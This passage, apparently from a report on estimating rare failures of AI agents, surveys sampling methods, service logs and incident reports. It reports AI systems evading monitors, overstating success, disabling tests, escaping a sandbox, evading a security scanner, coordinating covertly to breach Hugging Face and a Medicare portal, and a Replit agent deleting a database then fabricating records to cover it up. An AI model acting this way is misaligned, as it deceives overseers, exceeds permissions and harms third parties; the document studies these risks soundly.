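For example, suppose the payment agent misdirects one payment in a million, 0.2 per million by misreading the account number and 0.8 per million by matching the invoice to the wrong supplier. Estimating the total to within about 10% by direct testing would take 100 million payments. The table shows what happens when an evaluator instead tests an altered agent on 1,000 payments.

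| | Misread account number | Wrong supplier | Typical estimate from 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.2 per million | 0.8 per million | no failures seen |
| Well-altered agent | 2% | 8% | 1 per million |
| Badly altered agent | 10% | 0.1 per million | 0.2 per million |

The well-altered agent makes both errors 100,000 times as often as the original, so each failure has a weight of 1/100,000. About 100 of its 1,000 runs fail, so the weights add up to about 0.001. Dividing that sum by the 1,000 runs gives the correct rate of one per million, with a standard error of about 9.5% of that rate.

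The badly altered agent also fails about 100 times, but it almost never picks the wrong supplier. In nearly every test, all the failures are misread account numbers, each with a weight of 1/500,000, and the estimate is only a fifth of the true rate. An evaluator would see nothing wrong, because there are plenty of failures and their weights are equal. The method is right on average only because about one such test in 10,000 would include a wrong supplier. That failure would have a weight of 8 and raise the estimate to about 0.8%, or 8,000 times the true rate.

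Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If the altered system fails in a share *r* of its runs, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true rate, is

(1/*k*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *χ*²/*r*]

The first term is large when failures are still scarce, and the second is large when the alteration has made some kinds of failure much more common than others. *χ*² measures this unevenness, and is zero for the well-altered agent and about 640,000 for the badly altered one. The true standard error of the bad estimate is therefore 80 times the failure rate, but an evaluator who calculated the standard error from the 100 observed failures would get 9.5%.

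### What importance sampling has achieved

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to test five open-weight models on the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT suite. They first showed how much testing one answer per request can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests.

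Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of harmful responses with fewer samples by altering each model's internal activity to make such responses more likely. They also blended in the original model and searched for the settings that gave the steadiest estimates. Their results matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

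The accuracy of estimates for rarer failures is uncertain. Angell and colleagues compared their results with 10,000 direct samples per request, which would contain only about one harmful response if the true rate were 1 in 10,000. They also excluded requests for which direct sampling found no harm. A poorly chosen alteration increased the error, and the results depend on another AI model to judge which responses are harmful.

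The estimates were also very sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the riskiest rewording. An accurate estimate for one input can therefore be of little use for predicting the next, so a deployment forecast needs estimates for many inputs. Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the worst cases among the rest. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups, and the test did not include new kinds of request.

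Yang and colleagues estimated much rarer events by training an altered copy of the model. Their method needs a signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely, but no examples of the failure itself. They tested it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, and checked the results against separate estimates of each event's probability. When the event was that a particular token appeared, with a probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of repeated runs typically came within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

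Most of the 300 events were of this simple kind, in responses of up to 50 tokens, and the models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues chose such events because they could estimate the true probabilities precisely by another method. For a failure such as an agent deleting important data, evaluators would need a signal that covers every way it could happen. If the signal leaves some out, the weights can still pass the usual checks, as they did for the badly altered payment agent.

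### Splitting

Splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages, without changing the system. In a common version, evaluators test 1,000 random inputs and keep the 100 that came closest to failure. They make small random changes to these to produce 900 more inputs, each at least as close to failure as the furthest of the 100. Then they repeat the process with the new set of 1,000. Reaching each stage's threshold is about a tenth as likely as reaching the one before, so evaluators multiply the fractions from all the stages to estimate the probability of failure.

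Suppose the operator wants to know how often the payment agent would overpay an invoice by more than $1 million. If 10% of the inputs at the sixth stage lead to such an overpayment, its probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million. Reaching that stage takes 5,500 runs, whereas direct testing would take a million runs on average to produce one such overpayment. However, splitting requires a measure of how close each run came to failure. The size of the overpayment works here, but the operator would need a different measure for misdirected payments, because a payment goes either to the right account or to the wrong one.

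*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used splitting to estimate how often ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced extremely long or repetitive responses. The method needs only a model's responses, so it also works on models whose weights are not public. Each estimate took between 200 and 3,700 runs. At high reasoning-effort settings, the estimated probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average estimates agreed with direct sampling in four cases where the two could be compared, but the paper did not verify its estimates of much smaller probabilities.

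These probabilities apply to artificial prompts that Eshra and colleagues generated using another language model's vocabulary. Using a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The prompts were so unusual that the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not show how common these responses are in deployment. To estimate that, an operator would need a statistical model of its invoices good enough to generate variations as often as they occur in practice.

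In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried a type of splitting that searches a model's internal states instead of its inputs. They estimated the probability that very small models, with one to four layers, would output a particular next token, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no cases and gave an estimate of zero. Another method, which recombines parts of observed internal states, tended to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

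The best method depended on how heavily Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates. When they penalised errors in both directions about equally, splitting had the lowest overall error for two of the three models and nearly tied for the lowest on the other. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the method that overestimates did better. An insurer setting aside money for claims might reasonably prefer high estimates, but a company deciding which of many possible failures to audit first may need less biased ones. Parulekar and Liu used random tokens as inputs and describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified limits on risk.

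### From single responses to long agent runs

Nearly all of these experiments estimate the chance of a failure in a single response, but an agent may take hundreds of steps in a task. Importance sampling becomes harder as runs get longer, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If each step reduced the effective sample size by just 1%, a million runs of 1,000 steps would provide only as much information as 43 independent runs. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to conversations by simulating the user, but they have not tested this extension. The payment agent's short, separate tasks would be easier to study than a software project that lasts for days.

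Evaluators also have to run these tests without causing real losses. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that importance sampling and splitting deliberately produce many failures, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe. An altered payment agent that fails in a tenth of its runs must never have access to a real bank account. But an agent may behave differently if it can tell that the bank is simulated. The weights correct for the changes that evaluators make to the model, but not for this or other differences between the test and the real workplace.

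These methods also cannot account for kinds of input that nobody thought to include, such as a new type of fraud. Importance sampling could show that the agent accepts a known kind of forged invoice once in a million attempts, but the yearly risk also depends on how many forgeries arrive and how much they improve.

Finally, these studies do not measure financial losses. Eshra and colleagues come closest, but the severity they measure is the length or repetitiveness of a response. The payment agent's operator could define several failures, such as misdirecting more than $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, and estimate the rate of each. This would estimate part of the loss distribution without waiting for large losses, but it would leave out indirect losses, such as fines.

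## Logs of agents in service

Logs of agents in service include kinds of input that evaluators did not think to test, and they show how often each kind occurs. They also show which permissions users granted and when people stepped in. Few such logs are public, and most of those come from programming, so their figures may not apply to an agent that pays invoices.

### Real tasks, users and permissions

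Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on the company's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email. A Claude model classified each call. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

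The share of irreversible actions affects how an assessor should count exposure, because the largest losses will probably come from those actions. The sample contained about 8,000 of them. If none had done any harm, which the study did not measure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 2,700 irreversible actions. Dividing by all calls would give a much lower bound, 1 in 330,000, but only because the count includes hundreds of thousands of file searches and edits. A record of mostly reversible calls would be weak evidence about the payment agent, because payments are hard to reverse.

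Anthropic could not tell from these calls whether an agent's financial trades were real or simulated, or whether a person checked the work later. It also could not link calls into whole tasks, so an agent that makes hundreds of calls per task counts for more in the data than one that makes a few.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code. A turn is the time the agent works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat. Typical use can therefore stay the same for months while the most extreme use, where tail risk is probably highest, changes a great deal.

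*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. Most coding benchmarks test whether an agent can solve a clearly specified problem, but the most common specific request in these sessions was to explain existing code, at 18% of prompts. Requests for new code made up 12%. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code that the developer kept rose from under 20% in February to over 50% eight months later. Logs from February could therefore have supported a much better forecast for March than for the autumn.

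### What the studies counted as failures

Logs rarely record losses directly, so researchers have to decide what counts as a failure. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate each session's success from 0 to 100, and 12.5% of sessions scored below 50. They read the 50 lowest-rated sessions and found that in most of them the user had stopped the agent early or the agent had done unrelated work. Neither necessarily causes a large loss. They also counted how often users interrupted or objected, and ran an automated scanner to find security flaws in the code.

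*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by researchers at the AI research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions for severe cases of evading a monitor or overstating success. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others disabled tests after reasoning that they should not do so.

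The largest sample comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents. It covered tens of millions of internal runs over five months, according to IT Brief UK, a technology news site. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them during deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level.

| Source | Sample | What counted as a failure | How often |
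|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code sessions in the dataset | User interrupted or objected | 50% of prompts |
| Baumann and colleagues | Almost 18,000 sessions | Success score below 50 | 12.5% of sessions |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | 8,600 sessions | Severe monitor evasion | About 2% of sessions |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | 8,600 sessions | Severe overstatement of success | About 2% of sessions |
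| IT Brief UK, on OpenAI | Tens of millions of runs | Alert at the highest severity | None |

These rates range from zero to one half, mainly because they measure different things. None is a rate of financial loss, and an insurer could not use any of them as one. For example, a user's objection might prevent a loss.

OpenAI's result looks like strong evidence that the most serious failures are rare. Ten million independent runs without one would put the upper bound on their rate at about 1 in 3.3 million, but only if the monitor caught every case. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is reassuring, but employees are most likely to report the failures that are easiest to notice.

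Some failures never enter a log. Baumann and colleagues calculated how their average success score of 73.2 would change if developers had abandoned some sessions before the software captured them. If these made up 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9. At 30%, it would fall to 51.2.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

An operator can repair or prepare for kinds of failure it has already seen, so the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is worth estimating separately. Biologists face the same problem when they catalogue animals and want to know the chance that the next one belongs to an unseen species. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen.

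To see why this works, suppose each observation is of kind *i* with probability *pᵢ*. The chance that *N* − 1 observations miss kind *i* and the next one finds it is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*N* − 1). Adding this up over all kinds gives the chance that the next observation is of a new kind:

Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*N* − 1)

Now consider the number of kinds that occur exactly once in *N* observations. The single occurrence of kind *i* could be any of the *N*, so the expected number is

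Σ *N* *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*N* − 1)

Dividing this by *N* gives the first sum. So, on average, the share of observations whose kind has occurred only once equals the chance that the next observation is of a new kind after *N* − 1 observations, which is nearly the same as the chance after *N*.

Suppose the payment agent's log contains 20 near misses, in which other software stopped a faulty payment before any money left. Eight were duplicates, five had the wrong amount, three used an old bank account, and two were in the wrong currency. One was addressed to a dissolved company, and one had the wrong tax number. Each of these last two is the only one of its kind, so there is about a 10% chance that the next near miss will be of a new kind. The estimated chance that the next payment will produce a new kind of near miss is 2 in 90,000.

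The chance of a new kind can only fall as the operator discovers more of them, as long as the agent and its work stay the same. If the estimate is right, the operator should therefore expect at most 0.7 new kinds in the next 30 days and at most eight in the next year. The yearly limit is loose because a kind discovered in the first month is no longer new in the second. Both figures are rough because they depend on only two near misses.

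The payment agent has had no actual losses, so the Good–Turing estimate for them is zero, which is too optimistic. Any loss would be of a new kind, so the earlier upper bound of one failure per 30,000 payments also applies to unseen kinds.

### A bound that allows repeated checks

An operator would naturally check such an estimate every few days and deploy the agent once it looks low enough. This invalidates an ordinary confidence bound, because each check has some chance of giving a misleadingly low estimate, and an operator who stops at the first low estimate will often stop at a misleading one.

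*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that stays valid however often the operator checks the results. It treats testing as a series of bets. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session is below 10%. Each session without one increases the money by 10%, and each session with one reduces it by 90%. If the true chance is 10% or more, the game does not favour the gambler, and the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. If the money does reach $20, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%.

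If no new kind of failure appears, this takes 32 sessions. An operator who set the number of sessions in advance and checked the results only at the end would need 29, so being able to check at any time adds only three sessions. The full method averages over bets of many sizes and many starting points. The later starting points matter because almost every failure early in testing is of a new kind, which would quickly ruin a gambler who started betting immediately.

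Li and colleagues tested the method on 5,001 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They had a language model look for concrete failures in the 1,033 sessions with success scores below 70, then used software to group the failures into 538 categories. They simulated 1,000 rounds of testing by drawing at random from 4,961 of the 5,001 sessions, so they could calculate the true chance of an unseen failure at every point.

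That chance began at about 15% and fell slowly. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the chance was below 10%. In 97.3% of the simulations, the upper bound stayed above the true value throughout the first 3,000 sessions. It was tighter than a standard Good–Turing bound, which is valid for only one check of the data, because it adapts to how often new failures appear.

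Checking thousands of sessions for failures takes a lot of work. Li and colleagues reduced the number of verified labels they needed from 3,045 to 896 by using a cheaper model that labelled about 82% of sessions correctly and verifying only some of its labels. However, testing then took 8,943 sessions.

The agents also failed in many different ways. If about 15% of the 5,001 sessions failed, roughly 750 failures were spread over 538 categories, so at least 326 categories occurred only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, someone who had studied every session should still expect at least 6.5% of further sessions, or about one in 15, to contain a new kind of failure. The simulations could not show this because they resampled the same sessions and so never produced a 539th category. Broader categories would give a lower figure, so an operator should count a failure as new only if the operator's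 existing precautions would not have prevented it.

Like the rule of three, this method would need about three million clean sessions to show that the chance was below one in a million. It also ignores severity. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on sampling can put an upper bound on the expected harm from unseen failures if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

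### Records made under human approval

Many companies have a person approve each of an agent's actions at first, then remove this step once enough actions have gone well. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, examined the common rule of ten clean approvals. By the zero-failure formula, ten approvals without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 25.9%. With a flat prior, the chance that the eleventh action fails is about 8%. An operator willing to accept a 5% failure rate would need 59 clean approvals, or 149 for a 2% rate.

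Taneja and Weber point out that even these numbers measure the agent and the reviewer together. If the reviewer rejected the agent's bad proposals, the approved actions show how well the reviewer worked. The operator needs to know how often the agent will fail once it runs without the reviewer.

Suppose another company uses the payment agent but has a clerk approve every payment, and it also records 90,000 payments without a loss. The bound of one failure per 30,000 payments applies to the agent and the clerk together. A clean record is weaker evidence about the agent alone when the clerk catches more of its faulty payments. If the clerk catches 90% of them, the bound for the agent is one failure per 3,000 payments. If the clerk catches 99%, it is one per 300, or more than three failures a day.

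To learn about the agent, the company has to count as a failure every payment the clerk rejected or corrected. It also needs to know how many failures the clerk missed, which it could estimate by adding invoices with known errors. Taneja and Weber, who work for a company that develops software to control agents' actions, instead reset the count of clean approvals to zero after each rejection. They calculate that an agent with a failure rate of exactly 5% would need 392 approvals on average to reach 59 in a row.

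This rule has a weakness similar to that of repeated checks, because any agent that sometimes succeeds will eventually succeed enough times in a row to pass. An agent that fails 10% of the time, twice the accepted rate, would reach 59 successes in a row after about 5,000 approvals on average, or five days at 1,000 payments a day. The full count of approvals and rejections would reveal the problem, but the length of the latest run would not.

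Users also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention. In the study's wider sample of tool calls, human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%). A record collected mostly under close supervision can therefore make an agent look safer than it will be later, when its users trust it with harder work.

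### What a large log could not settle

A log records only what happened under the rules in force at the time. In an experiment with a coding agent in a test environment, Zhao and colleagues logged 7,200 episodes and asked whether the log was enough to judge two proposed changes. Each would block some risky actions and let the agent try something else. They would approve a change if the agent caused harm, defined as breaking a set rule, in no more than 25% of episodes and still completed enough of its tasks.

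The log was not enough to decide whether to approve either change, because it contained no refusals and so did not show what the agent would do after one. It was compatible with harm in 24% to 35% of episodes under the first change and 10% to 45% under the second. Zhao and colleagues then reran only the episodes in which the new rule would have refused an action, starting from saved copies of the agent's environment at that point. The reruns gave estimates of 27.9% and 15.8%, compared with 28.8% and 16.5% when they ran the changed systems in full. Both methods led to rejecting the first change and approving the second.

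These harm rates are much higher than those that matter for tail risk, but the same problem arises with rare losses. Suppose the payment agent's company wants to block all payments above $100,000. From the log of 90,000 payments, it can count how many the new limit would have blocked, but it can't tell whether the agent would then leave a $150,000 invoice unpaid or split it into two payments that both get through.

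### What a log needs to record

To support a tail estimate, a log needs to record how often the agent faces the situations that could cause a large loss. For the payment agent, the log would need to include the amount of each payment, whether the supplier's account was new, and whether a person approved the payment. The company could then count the large, unapproved payments to new accounts. If only 300 of the 90,000 payments were in that group, the upper bound on the group's failure rate would be about 1%.

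Each entry also needs the version of the model, prompt, tools and permissions in use. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the starting conditions of 99 logged episodes, it reproduced none of them exactly. Records from an old version may still be somewhat informative about a new one, but an analyst can give them less weight only if the log shows where each version begins.

Near misses are the most useful entries when there are no losses. The log should include every payment that the agent proposed but something else stopped, with the amount and the reason it was stopped. The 20 near misses in the example above made it possible to estimate the chance of a new kind of error. Their amounts would give a first indication of how large a loss could be, although payments that get past every check may differ from those that are stopped.

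The log should record whether harm occurred and when. Zhao and colleagues studied a change that would end an episode at the first action a monitor considered too risky. Using 300 episodes with the time of each harmful action recorded, they put an upper bound of 6.4% on the rate of harm after the change. Without those times, the best bound was 15.9%, because they could not tell whether the harm came before or after the agent would have stopped. For the payment agent, the company should record both when a faulty payment left the account and when someone discovered it, since some losses are found only much later.

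Where possible, these entries should come from the bank and the payment software rather than from the agent's own account. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that the coding agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions. A log based on its summaries would have recorded those sessions as clean.

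## Incident reports and incident counts

A company's logs cover only its own agents, but incident reports also describe failures elsewhere, including some far larger than any in a short record. A good report can establish that a type of failure is possible, how much damage it did, and how long it went unnoticed, but estimating how often such failures happen also requires knowing how much the agents were used.

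Suppose a newspaper reports that another company's copy of the payment agent sent $3 million to a fraudster. If ten companies had each run the agent for 90 days at 1,000 payments a day, that would be one failure in 900,000 payments. If 10,000 companies had done so, it would be one in 900 million. The article could be identical in both cases, but operators would still learn from it that a $3 million loss is possible, which they could not have learned from 90,000 payments without a loss.

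Three incidents from 2026 show what else we can learn from such reports. All three involved models that OpenAI was testing or using internally, and in at least two the models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often customers' agents fail.

### Failures that appear only in long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. In one case, it was told to post an experiment's results only on Slack, but it followed the experiment's public rules, which called for posting on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, a point at which earlier models had given up.

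OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and evaded a security scanner that had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions for longer, added a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. By 20 July, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards for several weeks.

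A failure that takes an hour to develop can't appear in a ten-minute test. Suppose an operator has 90,000 runs without a failure, but only 1% lasted more than an hour. For failures that occur only in those longer runs, the upper confidence bound is 1 in 300, not 1 in 30,000. OpenAI doesn't give the number or length of its runs, so outsiders can't calculate even a rough rate. For the payment agent, 90,000 short tasks would provide almost no evidence of what would happen if the company let it spend a week resolving a dispute with a supplier.

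The post also shows why a report should record the harm a failure could have caused. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying some situations in which the model had misbehaved, and judged every action the safeguards missed to be of low severity. One of these actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no harm only because it timed out before running.

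### Failures that spread between agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of agents took part and were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

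The first signs had appeared two months earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May. An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant these findings were. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out that it was responsible on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

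The agents were not independent trials, because they recruited and helped one another, and METR found that they reached milestones they could not have reached alone. If we treated them as independent and OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for example, 700 attackers would imply a failure rate of 3.5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.2% to 3.8%. If we instead count the whole test as one failed trial, the data only rule out a failure rate below 5% for tests of this kind.

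The usual correction for effective sample size doesn't fully solve this problem, because it reflects how similar the agents' outcomes were under the test conditions, and the number of agents was one of those conditions. A single agent would have had no other agents to share its discoveries with. A failure rate measured on ten agents may therefore be far too low for 10,000 that can communicate with each other.

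The failures also had a common trigger. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These were 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those the agents discussed in their messages. An operator worried about similar behaviour should count how often its agent faces a task it can't complete. For the payment agent, such a task could be an invoice with no matching order, and a record of routine invoices might contain very few of these.

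METR's findings have limits too. METR had about 1,300 transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, which it says are often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, the agents had falsified passages, though only on a small scale. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information, but METR says that it removed nothing important without saying so.

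According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to identify the models involved, the conditions, the active safeguards and the root cause, and to assess whether the planned fixes would work. Estimating an incident rate would also require the number of similar runs that ended without an incident.

### A breach discovered weeks later

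The third incident took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released to Australia's parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of past runs. It notified the agency in charge of the portal on 10 September.

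OpenAI did not record the breach for up to 54 days, and the agency did not learn of it for 83 days. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed the breach.

The other reports lack an exposure count. This review covers billions of runs, but dividing one breach by that number would be misleading because many of the runs may have had no internet access or no reason to visit a government website. The review could also count only the failures it recognised.

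### Correcting a record for late discovery

Late discovery makes a track record look safer than it is, and the effect is largest when the record is short. To correct for it, suppose that failures occur at a constant rate and that the time to discovery follows an exponential distribution with an average of *m* days. A failure on day *t* of a *T*-day record has a probability of 1 − e^(−(*T* − *t*)/*m*) of coming to light by the end. Averaging this over all the days gives the share of failures that the record has revealed so far:

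1 − (*m*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*m*))

If discovery takes 60 days on average, a 90-day record should reveal only about 48% of its failures. A 90-day record with no known failures is therefore equivalent to only about 43 days without failures under immediate discovery. For the payment agent, this raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 30,000 payments to about 1 in 14,500. The bound on expected failures over the next 30 days rises from one to about two, and the bound for the next year rises from 12 to about 25.

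| Average time to discovery | A 30-day record counts as | A 90-day record counts as | A one-year record counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 20 days | 80 days | 355 days |
| 60 days | 6 days | 43 days | 305 days |
| 180 days | 2 days | 19 days | 209 days |

If a record is much longer than the average discovery delay, the delay effectively shortens it by about that average, which is a small part of the total. But a 30-day record effectively loses nearly 80% of its length when discovery takes 60 days on average. If the company replaced the payment agent's model on day 60 and counts only the 30 days since, the bound on expected failures in the next 30 days is 14.

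The company can recover some of this information by waiting. If it rechecks the same 90 days of payments 60 days later and still knows of no failures, those payments count as about 73 days. It could also shorten the delay by asking suppliers each week which payments they have received.

The average delay is hard to estimate from a short record, because the failures that take longest to discover are the least likely to be in it. If the true average is 60 days, the failures discovered within a 90-day record will have taken only about 23 days on average to discover. An operator who used that figure would correct far too little for undiscovered failures. The company could get a better estimate from older payments made by its staff, because most of the errors in them have had time to be discovered, although an agent's errors may be harder to notice.

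Insurers deal with the same problem when they set aside money for losses that customers have suffered but not yet reported. The exponential formula is only a rough model of reporting delays. It assumes that every failure eventually comes to light, but some never do, and an audit may uncover many at once.

### Counting incidents against usage

Incident databases combine many reports, so they can show trends that individual cases can't. Such a trend has to be compared with growth in usage before it is evidence about risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the insurance firm where Trout works, has tried to make this comparison with an index for 2023 to 2025. Trout and colleagues describe the goal as an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. The data sources cover such different things that the index measures only changes in the ratio of incidents to usage, not its level.

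The incident side averages four series, each scaled to its own 2023 level where data exist. One counts entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on news stories and volunteers. Another counts lawsuits about generative AI. The other two use figures disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the numbers of banned accounts, content-moderation actions and reports of child abuse material. The usage side averages the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, ChatGPT messages and tokens processed, along with companies' spending on access to models, which is counted twice.

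From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold, roughly doubling each year. Usage rose 19-fold, or by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80% over the two years. To test this result, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out each series in turn, then each possible pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. With any one series removed, the ratio in 2025 was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level.

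The ratio rose sharply only in the version that measured incidents solely from the two AI companies' disclosures. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to missing data for 2023.

Some of the published figures don't fit the method described. Removing one of five or six equally weighted parts can raise a simple average by at most a quarter, but removing ChatGPT's user numbers reportedly raises the usage index by 74%. This may be because of how the calculation handles series that begin only in 2024. The direction of the trend is therefore more reliable than its size.

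Removing one or two series also can't reveal a bias that most of them share. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents, because individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. If the share of incidents that became public fell from 10% in 2023 to 2% in 2025, this would explain the whole decline in the ratio. A count made early in 2026 would also miss failures from 2025 that nobody had noticed yet.

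Other biases push in the opposite direction. Companies find more misuse as they spend more on looking for it, and their figures include harm they prevented. Trout and colleagues could compare incidents with usage at a single provider only for OpenAI from 2024 to 2025. Content-moderation actions rose 5.1-fold and messages 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by about 12% that year, compared with an average of about 56% a year for the full index. Better detection may be hiding a larger improvement, but this comparison gives little support for a fall of 80%.

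Trout and colleagues acknowledge that three annual figures are too few to show a statistically significant trend, and that the incident index mixes actual harm, prevented harm and unproven allegations. The index gives a banned account and a lawsuit over a death equal weight if each adds the same percentage to its series. Most of the usage data concern consumers, and companies have reasons not to disclose their own agents' failures. The index is therefore weak evidence that AI systems became more reliable per use, and even weaker evidence about agents that make payments.

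### Whether the largest losses are growing

In the same report, Trout and colleagues argue that the largest losses from AI are growing, but they rely on examples instead of a count. Besides the Air Canada and Google cases, they point to lawsuits over deaths, which they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They also cite research suggesting that AI systems' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability. In one example that does involve an agent, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database after being told to make no changes, then created about 4,000 fake records to cover it up.

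These examples make larger losses plausible, but they do not measure a trend. Some of the amounts are claims or predicted settlements, and an author looking for large losses will choose the most striking cases. The largest loss also tends to grow as incidents become more common, even if the distribution of loss sizes stays the same. With a Pareto tail index of 1.2, 3.8 times as many incidents would make the year's largest loss about three times as large.

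Both trends can be true, because one concerns how often incidents occur per unit of usage and the other concerns how severe the worst ones are. If the index is accurate, the number of incidents still grew 3.8-fold because usage rose so much. If the average loss per incident had also doubled, total losses would have grown about 7.5-fold while the loss per unit of usage fell by about 61%. The average loss would have had to grow about fivefold to offset the fall in frequency. Nobody knows whether it did, because the index contains no data on losses, and when losses are heavy-tailed, their average depends on a few very large ones.

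Greater reliability may even lead to larger losses, because companies give more important work to agents they trust. If a new model misdirected a fifth as many payments, the payment agent's company might let it handle invoices five times as large. The expected loss would stay the same, but the largest possible payment error would be five times as large, and a 90-day record without a loss would become more likely.

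## How early risk estimates fared for other technologies

AI agents are too new for anyone to know whether today's estimates of their risk will prove right. Driverless cars, nuclear reactors, mortgage securities and cyber insurance have longer histories. In each field, people had to estimate the risk of rare losses before many had occurred, and we can now compare their estimates with what happened.

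### Driverless cars

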